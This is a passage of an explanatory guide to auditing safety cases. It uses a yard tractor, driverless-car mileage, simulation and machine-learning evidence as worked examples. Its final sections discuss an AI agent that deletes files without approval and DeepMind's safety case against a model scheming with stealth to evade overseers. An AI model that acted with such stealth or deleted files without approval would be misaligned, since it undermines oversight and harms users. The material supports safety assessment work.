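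*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scoring method. For each claim, assessors give separate scores for procedural support, which is a defined process for establishing the claim, and implementation support, which is proof that people applied the process. They also score the status of each piece of evidence independently of the claims. A manufacturer might earn a high procedural score for its written rain-test method but a low implementation score because its team skipped half the trials, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

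An auditor traces the claim about the tractor in rain by asking for each document or record it depends on. Any of these can look complete and still not support the claim or document above it.

| Step | What the auditor asks to see | How the trace can break |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The instruction the engineers worked to | The claim covers "a person", but the requirement covers "a standing adult" |
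| Training and test data | Images of people in rain, with their sources | The same recordings appear in both sets, so the test partly measures memory |
| Test result | The rain trials, with distances and software version | The team tested release 4.1, and the claim is about release 4.2 |
| Tool qualification | Proof that the program that scores the trials works correctly | The program counts a detection at any distance as a success |
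| Hazard log | The entry for striking a person in rain | An engineer closed the entry before the trials ended |
| Sign-off | Approval by somebody with authority to stop the release | The signature is older than the test report |

Tool qualification is the easiest of these to overlook, because the scoring program is used only in the laboratory. If the program counts late detections as successes, the test report can show a perfect result for a tractor that detects people too late to stop. The auditor has to check that the program scores correctly, for instance by having the team score a few trials by hand.

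Kymal, whose company Omnex trains auditors for the car industry, describes a similar trail from a carmaker's safety requirements to a small part inside a sub-subsystem. Several companies may make the pieces, so Kymal stresses configuration, the record of which versions go together. An auditor who follows the tractor's camera to its supplier might find that the supplier changed the lens coating in March, after the manufacturer had finished its rain trials.

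### Tracing a near miss up to the claim

An audit team can also start with an event and work back to the claim. Following ISO/IEC 42006, NABCB requires the team to be able to trace signs of incidents with serious effects on people back to the relevant parts of the management system. Tracing a near miss takes the same skill.

Suppose a visiting lorry driver crouches beside a trailer on a wet evening to look at a tyre. The tractor comes round the corner at 18 km/h and stops one metre away. Since it needs 7.5 metres to stop, it must have detected the driver at about 8.5 metres. Rain is falling at 4 millimetres an hour, well within the limit, so according to the claim the tractor should have detected the driver at 15 metres or more. The claim is therefore false on this occasion, even though the tractor avoided the driver.

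Several people have to pass on the report of this event before the safety case can be corrected. The driver tells a shift supervisor, who writes it in the depot's logbook, and the report may stop there because the depot belongs to the manufacturer's customer. If the manufacturer does receive it, a clerk may file it as a successful stop, since the tractor touched nobody. The engineers then need the tractor's data to establish the detection distance, but the recordings may be overwritten after three days. The engineers may also blame the driver's dark jacket and investigate no further. Even if they reopen the entry in the hazard log, the owner of the safety case may never hear that a claim depends on it.

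An auditor should pick a near miss from a depot's logbook and check whether the report reached the manufacturer. A sample from the manufacturer's incident database could not include reports that never arrived.

In this example, the upward trace leads to the same fault as the first row of the table. The engineers had worked to a requirement that specified a standing adult, but the driver was crouching. An auditor could have found the mismatch before the incident by comparing the wording of the claim with that of the requirement, although the word "standing" is easy to overlook.

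### What a random sample can miss

Suppose the tractor's safety case has 400 links between claims and evidence, and 20 of them are unsupported in one of the ways described. The auditors have time to trace 30. If they choose at random, the first link they draw has a 380 in 400 chance of being sound. If it is, 379 sound links remain among 399, and so on. The chance that all 30 are sound is the product of 30 such fractions:

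(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (351/371) ≈ 0.20

If auditors check 30 randomly chosen links in a safety case where one link in twenty is unsupported, they find nothing wrong about one time in five. Raising 0.95 to the 30th power gives an approximate probability of 0.21, which is slightly too high because each sound link they remove makes the unsupported ones a little more common among the rest.

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported link, the product has to be 0.05 or below. It is 0.051 if the auditor checks 54 links and 0.048 if the auditor checks 55, so the auditor needs to check at least 55. The following table also covers the case where only one link is unsupported. The chance of missing that link is the share of links that nobody checks.

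| Links checked, of 400 | Chance of missing all 20 unsupported links | Chance of missing a single unsupported link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 20% | 92.5% |
| 55 | 4.8% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 75% |

The last column is more worrying, because a single false claim about detecting people can kill somebody. Random sampling is good at revealing widespread carelessness but poor at finding an isolated mistake. If only one of the 400 links were bad, the auditors would have to check 380 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

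The auditors can also calculate how many unsupported links the sample might have missed. If all 30 links prove sound, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most 36 of the 400 (9 per cent) are unsupported. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the same kind of reasoning to tests. At 95 per cent confidence, 29 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in ten, but supporting a rate of at most one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials. The framework requires evaluators to set the threshold before the test, and auditors could likewise decide in advance how many unsupported links they are prepared to risk missing.

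An audit that finds one bad link will probably miss most of the others. A random sample of 55 links will contain, on average, fewer than three of the 20 bad ones, and if the manufacturer corrects only those, about 17 remain. An auditor who finds an unsupported link should therefore ask what caused it and look for others with the same cause. The ISA Working Group also expects assessors to revise their plans when evidence is unexpectedly weak.

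### Why auditors sample by risk

Few auditors would choose to sample at random, because a link about the tractor's paint would be as likely to be selected as one about detecting people. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 explains that auditors work from samples because their time and resources are limited, and that they should concentrate on significant matters. The 2026 edition keeps both the evidence-based and the risk-based approach among its principles.

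The standard covers both judgement-based and statistical sampling, and Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO 19011:2019* (2019), the local edition of the 2018 text, has a section on each. Effivity's *Internal Audit Sampling Methods That Pass Certification*, a software vendor's guide, lists the factors an auditor should weigh, including earlier audits, complexity, recent changes and known areas of risk. The ISA Working Group adds some specific to safety cases, such as new technology, reused components and a developer whose earlier cases were weak. Both inexperience and long experience can lead to mistakes, because newcomers are unfamiliar with the work and experienced people can become complacent.

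Suppose the auditors decide that 80 of the tractor's 400 links deserve most attention because they concern people or changed in the latest release, and draw their 30 at random from those 80. If 12 of the 20 unsupported links are in this group, the chance of missing all 12 falls to about 0.2 per cent. If only one is there, the auditors miss it 62.5 per cent of the time, and if none is, they cannot find any. The 30 checks can therefore do much better or much worse than a random sample of all 400 links, depending on how many unsupported links are in the group the auditors chose.

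The auditors also can no longer generalise their result to the whole case. A clean result from the 80 links supports an estimate for those 80 only, not for the other 320. If the auditors pick individual links by judgement rather than at random, they have no statistical estimate.

Judgement also has the advantage of accounting for shared causes of failure, which the calculation leaves out. One faulty scoring program might leave a dozen links unsupported, and an auditor who examines the program finds all of them at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. Twelve test reports from the same faulty program provide much less support than twelve independent reports would.

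A sensible compromise would be to check every link under the most serious claims and a random sample of the rest. The auditors might trace all 25 links beneath the claim about people in rain, plus 30 of the remaining 375. They could then vouch for each of the 25 and put a rough upper limit on the number of faults among the 375. The general clauses on gathering evidence that NABCB reproduces set no fixed sample size and require only "appropriate sampling", so a reader needs to know how the auditors chose the links as well as how many they checked.

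### Closing meeting, report and decision

When the auditors have agreed on their conclusions, they present them to the client's managers at a closing meeting, where the two sides set a deadline for the client to respond to any nonconformities. The auditors must also explain that the result is uncertain because their evidence came from a sample. If the two sides still disagree about a finding, the auditors record the disagreement and refer it to the certifier.

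The auditors may describe a nonconformity in detail, but they must not suggest its cause or a solution. In the tractor's case, they could report that the requirement covers only standing adults, and the manufacturer would have to work out why and how to fix it. If the auditors designed the remedy, they would be checking their own idea at the next visit, though their silence can seem unhelpful to a client paying for expert attention. Independent safety assessors work somewhat more informally. ISA Working Group encourages them to raise potentially important concerns early, and lets the client comment on a draft report but not veto it or require changes.

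The written report gives the scope, the criteria, the dates and places, the findings with their evidence, any departure from the plan and any unresolved issues. It also includes a statement that the audit relied on sampling. The report goes to the client, and under the confidentiality clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certifier generally cannot disclose information about the client without the client's written consent. People who see only the certificate may therefore never see the statement about sampling.

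The people who carried out the audit cannot make the certification decision, which protects it from any sympathy they developed for the client during the visit. Other competent people at the certifier review the report, the client's response and the auditors' recommendation, and check that the client has dealt with each finding as its grade requires. These reviewers work from the file, so they have no way of noticing a problem that a careless audit left out. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate.

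An assessment of a safety case may end without a certificate. Schnelle and colleagues intend their scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and describe the method as "not conclusive on its own". The independent assessor's opinion is itself a kind of argument, and the ISA Working Group requires the assessor to justify it with evidence.

### Surveillance and renewal

A management system certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of renewal, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits include on-site work but need not cover the whole system. Among other things, the auditors look at complaints, changes, the client's internal audits and its response to earlier findings. The certifier may also review the client's promotional material,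 which would be a useful check on announcements like the one Gatik had to correct.

The auditor and the decision-maker are less strictly separated during this period. NABCB reproduces a clause that lets the certifier maintain a certificate on the team leader's positive conclusion, without a further independent decision, as long as other competent staff monitor the surveillance work. Someone outside the audit team must still review a major nonconformity or anything else that might lead to suspension.

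Between visits the certifier depends largely on the client, which must report without delay any change that may affect whether the management system can meet the standard. The certifier can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints. If the lorry driver at the depot complained to the certifier, for example, an auditor could arrive before the tractor overwrote its recordings.

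In the third year, the certifier audits the whole management system again and considers how it has performed since the last full audit. If this work is unfinished when the certificate expires, the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore the certificate if the outstanding work is completed within six months. Otherwise, the client must go through at least stage 2 again.

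## What evidence is enough

After tracing a claim down to its evidence, an auditor must decide whether that evidence is good enough. It must be relevant to the claim, come from a trustworthy source and be strong enough to support the claim, and the developer must have answered any serious doubts about it. Assessors judge most of this without a numerical threshold. For rare events such as fatal crashes, however, they can calculate the minimum amount of evidence needed, and test driving alone can hardly ever provide it.

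### Relevance, origin and strength

The yard tractor's manufacturer claims that the tractor detects people at 15 metres or more in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers ran 40 trials with a dummy under sprinklers, and the tractor detected the dummy in time in all of them. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a claim about "something measured" (the tractor passed 40 trials) from a claim about "something useful" (it detects people in rain). The test records can settle the first claim, but the second also needs reasons to believe that the dummy resembles a person and the sprinklers resemble rain.

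Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count covered only planes that had come back. The holes showed where a plane could survive damage, so the armour belonged on the engines.

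A safety indicator can improve even as a system becomes less safe. For example, a campus shuttle might log the distance at which it first detects each pedestrian. The log would leave out anyone the shuttle never detected, so if a software update made the shuttle miss people it used to detect late, the average detection distance would increase.

An auditor needs to know who produced the evidence, what methods and tools they used, and what they left out. The manufacturer should be able to provide records of the 40 rain trials its engineers reported and of any they abandoned or excluded.

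Bloomfield and Rushby judge strength by how far the evidence should change an assessor's mind. One of their measures, named after the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is:

strength = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a tractor that meets the claim would pass all 40 trials 95 per cent of the time. If the dummy always stood upright in a bright jacket, a tractor that does not meet the claim might still pass them all 80 per cent of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is only about 1.2, so an assessor who started at 50 per cent confidence in the claim should move to 54 per cent. If the dummy often crouched in dark clothes, the inadequate tractor might pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 19, and the same result should raise the assessor's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent.

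These probabilities are guesses, so the answer is no more precise than they are. The exercise is still useful because the assessor has to consider how easily an unsafe tractor could have produced the same results.

It also explains why assessors value variety. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a further piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if the claim is also true. After 40 passes, a forty-first is already expected, so it adds little. An optical analysis of how much water on the lens the camera can tolerate would probably add more than another afternoon of testing under the same sprinklers.

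### Counterexamples and doubts about the evidence

Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others show only that the evidence does not support it. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, describe defeaters that rebut a claim, undermine evidence or undercut an inference. In the tractor's case:

- A recording shows the tractor detecting a crouching driver at only 8.5 metres in light rain. This rebuts the claim, because it is a counterexample.
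- The rain gauge was broken on the day of the trials. This undermines the evidence, although the claim may still be true.
- The dummy reflects radar much better than a person does. The trials happened exactly as recorded, but this undercuts the step from detecting dummies to detecting people.

After a counterexample, the manufacturer has to change the tractor or narrow the claim, because further successful trials cannot make the original claim true. If it narrows the claim to standing adults, it has to protect crouching adults in some other way. If a gauge was broken, the manufacturer may only need to replace it and run another day of trials. An auditor who reported the broken gauge as proof that the tractor was unsafe would be overstating the finding.

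Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a claim whose evidence is in doubt becomes "unsupported" rather than false, and so does every higher claim that depends on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. If someone doubts that the monitoring is fast enough, the developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument to address it, or record it as a residual doubt, which the decision-maker knowingly accepts.

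Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case complete when its assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a sensible stopping point, but it depends on the assessors' judgement of which doubts are credible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that practitioners still have to choose their own thresholds for particular systems and risks.

Attempts to replace this judgement with a single number have worked poorly. Graydon and Holloway (NASA, 2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They altered each method's original examples and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

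Bloomfield and Rushby's own early method had an odd property too. It multiplied the confidence in each piece of evidence, so 30 pieces at 99 per cent each gave 74 per cent overall, and deleting ten of them raised the total to 82 per cent. They noticed this themselves and expected human assessors to correct for it, but in August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a replacement that takes account of how each claim divides into smaller ones.

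### How many miles a car would have to drive

Driving on real roads tests the whole vehicle in the place where people will use it. Suppose a driverless car has the same small chance, r, of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−rn).

A developer wants to show, with confidence C, that the rate is below r. The failure-free record must be long enough that a car with a rate of exactly r would have only a 1 − C chance of achieving it:

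e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so n is about 300 million miles for a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car whose true rate is at or above that limit would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. This is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that a car with such a record is safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, using the accident rates of human drivers in the United States. The mileages in the last two rows below follow from the same formula.

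| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A developer can therefore get useful evidence about injuries from test driving, but not about deaths.

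These mileages are minimums, because they apply only if nothing goes wrong. One fatal crash would raise the 300 million miles to about 474 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, if the rate is close to that of human drivers.

By 2024, Waymo had published data from 22 million miles, enough to compare injury rates. Even if nobody had died, those miles could have shown only that the fatality rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025, so large fleets can now accumulate this kind of evidence, but they do so after release and over many software versions.

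### How an auditor checks the assumptions

The formula depends on a constant rate, representative miles and an unchanged system. The rate can differ between roads, because the formula works equally well with an average, but that average must not drift. It can drift as sensors age, brakes wear and winter brings snow. An auditor can check for this by comparing the record across seasons and vehicle ages. Deaths should be too rare for this comparison, so the auditor has to use a more common event, such as emergency braking.

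Representative miles are harder to obtain. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, wrote that the miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers being compared. He was adding to a colleague's summary of the RAND figures on a mailing list for safety engineers.

Suppose a car causes no deaths in good conditions but ten per 100 million miles on wet nights. If a fifth of its miles in service are on wet nights, its overall rate is two per 100 million, twice the limit. If the developer drives only one test mile in fifty on wet nights, the rate during testing is 0.2 per 100 million, and the car has a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 million test miles without a death. If testing had the same mix of conditions as service, that chance would be about 0.25 per cent.

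The auditor should compare test miles with expected service miles by road type, hour and weather, and by combinations of these, because a developer could test extensively in rain and in darkness but rarely in both at once.

To check that the system stayed the same, the auditor needs to know which release drove which miles. If 30 releases shared 300 million miles equally, each drove 10 million, which on its own is only enough to support a claim that the rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. The developer can add the miles together only if it can argue that none of the changes made the car more dangerous.

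Auditors also need to check the count of failures. During most tests a trained driver can take over, and Kalra and Paddock describe how developers later work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. If that analysis is too generous, the developer will record miles as failure-free when the car would almost certainly have crashed. An auditor can repeat the analysis for a sample of takeovers, using different assumptions about how pedestrians or other drivers would have reacted.

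### Why developers combine several kinds of evidence

Aircraft makers face a larger version of the mileage problem. Catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Authorities still certify aircraft, and the safety record suggests they are right to.

Engineers know a good deal about an aircraft before they test it. If a system runs for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the best estimate of its chance of running another n hours without failure is about 50 per cent. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident from design reviews and analysis that it contains no critical faults, the same test makes it likely to run for another 10n hours without failure. The first certificate also has to cover only a few aircraft for a few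 months, after which their flights provide more evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that about 10,000 hours of testing might then be adequate.

Driverless-car developers would like to make the same argument, but it depends on engineers having a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, and nobody understands a neural network that recognises pedestrians that well. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument mainly to traditional software and leave machine learning to other papers. Developers can still establish a good deal by analysis, for example that the brakes work if one computer fails, or that a simple separate program stops the car when its laser scanner detects an obstacle. They need other support for a claim that the network will recognise a person in an unfamiliar costume.

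Developers therefore divide the work among several methods. In a simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without endangering anybody. On a test track, they can test with real brakes and real rain, but only in situations that somebody thought to stage. On public roads, they can also encounter situations that nobody anticipated. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for automated driving on limited-access highways, helps developers allocate test cases among all three. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) describes how to evaluate test cases by criteria such as how common, critical and complex a scenario is.

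Developers also use leading indicators, which are frequent events that warn of rare ones. A developer needs only 30,000 miles without a late pedestrian detection to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of late detections is below one per 10,000 miles. But to conclude anything about deaths, the developer must also argue that reducing late detections reduces deaths, and say by how much. An update could reduce late detections in daylight while increasing the much rarer ones at night that kill people. An auditor should ask for evidence that the indicator has predicted serious events in the past, or at least for a physical reason why it should.

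### When a simulation is credible

A simulation of a billion miles is useful only if the simulated world resembles the real one in the relevant respects. Engineers check this by running the same test in both. Suppose the tractor detects a dummy at 13 metres on a wet track but at 16 metres in the simulation. The simulation overestimates the detection distance by 3 metres in these conditions. If it then predicts 17 metres in a similar scene that nobody has tried on the track, the real distance may be only about 14, below the 15 metres in the claim. Repeating the simulation a million times would not remove this error, because every run uses the same unrealistically clear rain.

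The engineers should decide beforehand how large a difference between simulation and reality they will accept, and rely on the simulation only in the range where they have compared the two. If the simulation matches reality in rain of 2 and 5 millimetres an hour, that is weak support for its results at 10 millimetres an hour. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that the simulation software also needs tool qualification under ISO 26262, and treats validating the simulation models as a further task.

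According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, ISO/PAS 34506 is the first international standard to provide a method for judging a whole simulation environment. The news became public on 5 November 2026, although ISO (2026) lists the publication date as 7 October. The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full international standard.

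The new standard qualifies a simulation environment based on how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it. Use matters because even a good simulation can produce bad evidence when an engineer applies it to a question it wasn't built to answer.

ISO/PAS 34506 covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the driving software a recording, and the software's decisions cannot change what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the scene changes in response to what the simulated vehicle does, such as braking. Closed-loop tests can reveal the consequences of a decision, but small errors may accumulate as the vehicle moves away from anything that happened on a real road. ISO lists set-ups ranging from a purely simulated system to a real vehicle connected to a simulated environment.

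The standard does not cover validating individual models, such as those of a camera or the vehicle's movement, or evaluating the driving system itself. Even if a simulation environment has qualified, an auditor therefore still needs evidence about the rain model and about what the tractor did in the simulated rain. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driverless-car developer that contributed to the standard, said he looked forward to the standard covering "the latest advances in simulation methods".

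The standard matters in practice because of the UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, R185, and a related global technical regulation, GTR 26. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. Highways News reports that the standard can support this evidence but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

### Evidence about machine learning

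A machine-learning component needs further evidence because its behaviour comes largely from its training data. An auditor can check whether the data covers each condition in the operational design domain, and then whether it covers combinations of those conditions. The tractor's data set might contain 200,000 images of people, including 30,000 taken in rain and 5,000 of people crouching, but none of anybody crouching in the rain at night.

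The test image labels need their own check, because a network that overlooks the same crouching figure as the labellers will appear to have made no mistake. A second team can label a sample without seeing the first team's answers, and the auditor can then compare the two sets. If the labellers miss one person in a hundred, the developer cannot use their labels to show that the network misses only one in a thousand.

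High average accuracy can hide very poor performance on a small group. Suppose 10,000 test images each show one person, and a network detects 99.5 per cent of them, missing 50. If 50 of the images show wheelchair users and the network misses 20 of those, it misses 40 per cent of wheelchair users. Even a perfect score on those 50 images would be weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence the true miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent. The evidence would be weaker still if all 50 images came from one video of one person.

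Robustness is the ability to keep working when the input changes slightly. Engineers can test it by adding water drops, glare or a sticker to an image and recording how the result changes. The rate at which performance declines matters. If a detector loses a metre of range with each additional millimetre of rain, the developer has an obvious place to set a limit, but if it works perfectly at 9 millimetres and fails completely at 11, there is little margin for error in measuring the rain.

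ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system's abilities are insufficient or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It requires the developer to identify these insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. The developer then reduces the risk from known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones, so that the risk from both is acceptably low. The developer must also set criteria for accepting the remaining risk and collect evidence that the system meets them. An auditor should be wary of a short list of known insufficiencies, because it may be the result of a limited search.

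Some developers add a monitor that checks the network while the vehicle is running, for instance by comparing the camera's readings with those of a laser scanner. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. One pedestrian in 10,000 then goes unnoticed. But if heavy rain causes half the mistakes and also impairs the monitor, so that it catches only 20 per cent of those, about one pedestrian in 2,200 goes unnoticed. The developer therefore has to test the monitor in the conditions in which the network fails. It also has to show that the vehicle can still stop after an alarm, and that false alarms are rare enough for staff to leave the monitor switched on.

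ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI inside road vehicles. It requires the developer to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage data sets through their own life cycle, analyse how the component could fail, test it, and plan measures for when the vehicle is in use. The developer must then combine the results in an argument that the component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. Like UL 4600, the specification leaves the developer to choose and defend the figures, such as the proportion of wheelchair users that a network may fail to detect.

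ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers the whole automated driving system (ISO, 2025). It applies to systems that drive themselves under defined conditions, including those that may ask a person in the vehicle to take over. Developers have to set criteria for acceptable risk, derive safety requirements from them, design the system to meet those requirements, verify and validate it, and monitor it in service. The document also includes optional examples, such as a numerical risk criterion and a way to validate a system by calculating collision rates.

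*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083. ISO/TS 5083 has limits as a set of audit criteria. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. Its annex on AI is only informative, so an auditor who found badly labelled training data could not record a nonconformity against that annex. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025.

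### Confirmation bias

A safety case can contain all this evidence and still mislead, because people who start from the claim that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the best-known form of this objection to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who discussed safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A neat diagram may make this bias worse, since every box under the top claim contains a reason to believe it.

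Diemert and colleagues quote the official Nimrod review's finding that everybody involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who favour safety cases, call the objection credible in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* Like Buhl and colleagues, they find little evidence that safety cases work, but they add that the same is true of most safety activities, so it makes sense to compare safety cases with the alternatives.

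Hawkins proposes that developers pause after each level of the safety case's argument and look for challenges to it before they continue. For an insulin pump, they might first divide the top claim into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before gathering evidence for any of these, they would ask whether the list omits a hazard. They are then more likely to find a challenge while the engineers can still change the design.

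Eliminative argumentation, which Diemert and colleagues use, puts defeaters into the diagram itself. Confidence grows with each doubt resolved, and unresolved doubts stay visible. Diemert and colleagues admit that this only changes the question from whether the evidence is complete to whether the list of doubts is complete. But that seems a better question for an outsider, who may think of a doubt the engineers missed even without knowing the system's design.

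Another remedy is a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes actively searching for defeaters, reasons the safety argument might fail, central to its method, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote counter-cases as part of their process. Someone whose task is to argue that the tractor will hit a person in the rain has a reason to look for gaps in the tests, such as the lack of a crouching dummy.

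There is some evidence that a language model can help people find more defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes tests of a model that suggests them. Three reviewers judged only about 5 per cent of 171 suggestions to be irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners then used the tool and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to their cases. The people and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed.

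These results suggest that an engineer and a model should search together. The practitioners' willingness to adopt a suggestion shows only that they found it useful. The results do not establish that the resulting safety cases were more accurate, much less that the systems were safer. To find that out, researchers would have to plant known faults in several safety cases and compare how many each method reveals.

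Developers also need to record the defeaters they find. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which could help a team notice a kind of doubt it has not considered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers and finds that developers document defeaters inconsistently and often give no reason for dismissing one. It proposes a standard card that records who raised the doubt, why it matters, which part of the system it affects and how the developer answered it. The researchers have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how well other people can use them.

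Such a record would help an auditor even if the developer had rejected most of the doubts in it. If the tractor's engineers had considered that a driver might be crouching, but dismissed the possibility because "drivers stay in their cabs", the auditor could go to the depot and see whether they do.

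## Access: what the reviewer is allowed to see

Outside reviewers of frontier AI models depend on developers for access to non-public information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who grant this access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some reviewers have worked from a published paper alone, while others have read confidential reports, questioned staff, tested unreleased models or analysed internal data.

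### Levels of access

Suppose an AI developer's staff use an agent, an AI model that can act on a computer by itself. The developer claims that the agent never deletes a file without a person's approval, and reports no unapproved deletions in 300 tests.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can find out | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether 300 clean tests would support the claim | The tests happened as described, and the developer left none out |
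| Confidential documents | The team ran 340 tests and excluded 40 | The records are complete |
| Interviews | Why the team excluded the 40 | Staff remember correctly and speak freely |
| Direct testing | How the agent treats files that the reviewer chose | The agent behaves the same way in daily use |
| Internal data | Whether the logs of daily use contain unapproved deletions | The logs are complete |

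A reviewer who sees only the published report can already object to the claim that the agent "never" makes an unapproved deletion. With 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean tests show only that it does so in fewer than about 1 per cent of runs. But if the agent made unapproved deletions in four of the 40 excluded tests, the full record would be four failures in 340, and the true rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent. The reviewer could not learn about those failures from the published report.

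Developers can also grant these kinds of access in any combination. A reviewer may see years of internal data but be unable to query the model, so "deep access" means little without a list of what it included.

### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their safety case about scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model used inside the company. The argument relies on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. In outline:

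1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "stealth" and "situational awareness" mean the same thing in each. DeepMind supported the first premise with published work and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for real ones.

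*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the safety case's first author, clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

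The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed with Rushby. The method requires an answer to each credible doubt. It also requires every step from lower claims to a higher one to state why the lower claims are enough. Where a step relies on a general theory, such as the theory that severe harm requires stealth, reviewers test the theory separately.

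After their first reading, the team checked what the case covered and whether its logic held. They made their own model of the system, because DeepMind had not published one, and identified four ways severe harm could occur. Two members then reviewed every element of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. Others weighed the evidence and looked for counterexamples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases.

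### What the reviewers found

The most basic problem was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind researchers described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers could not assess a claim about an undefined harm, so they set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

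They also could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. A model that helps a few researchers needs a much less demanding safety case than one that helps maintain Android.

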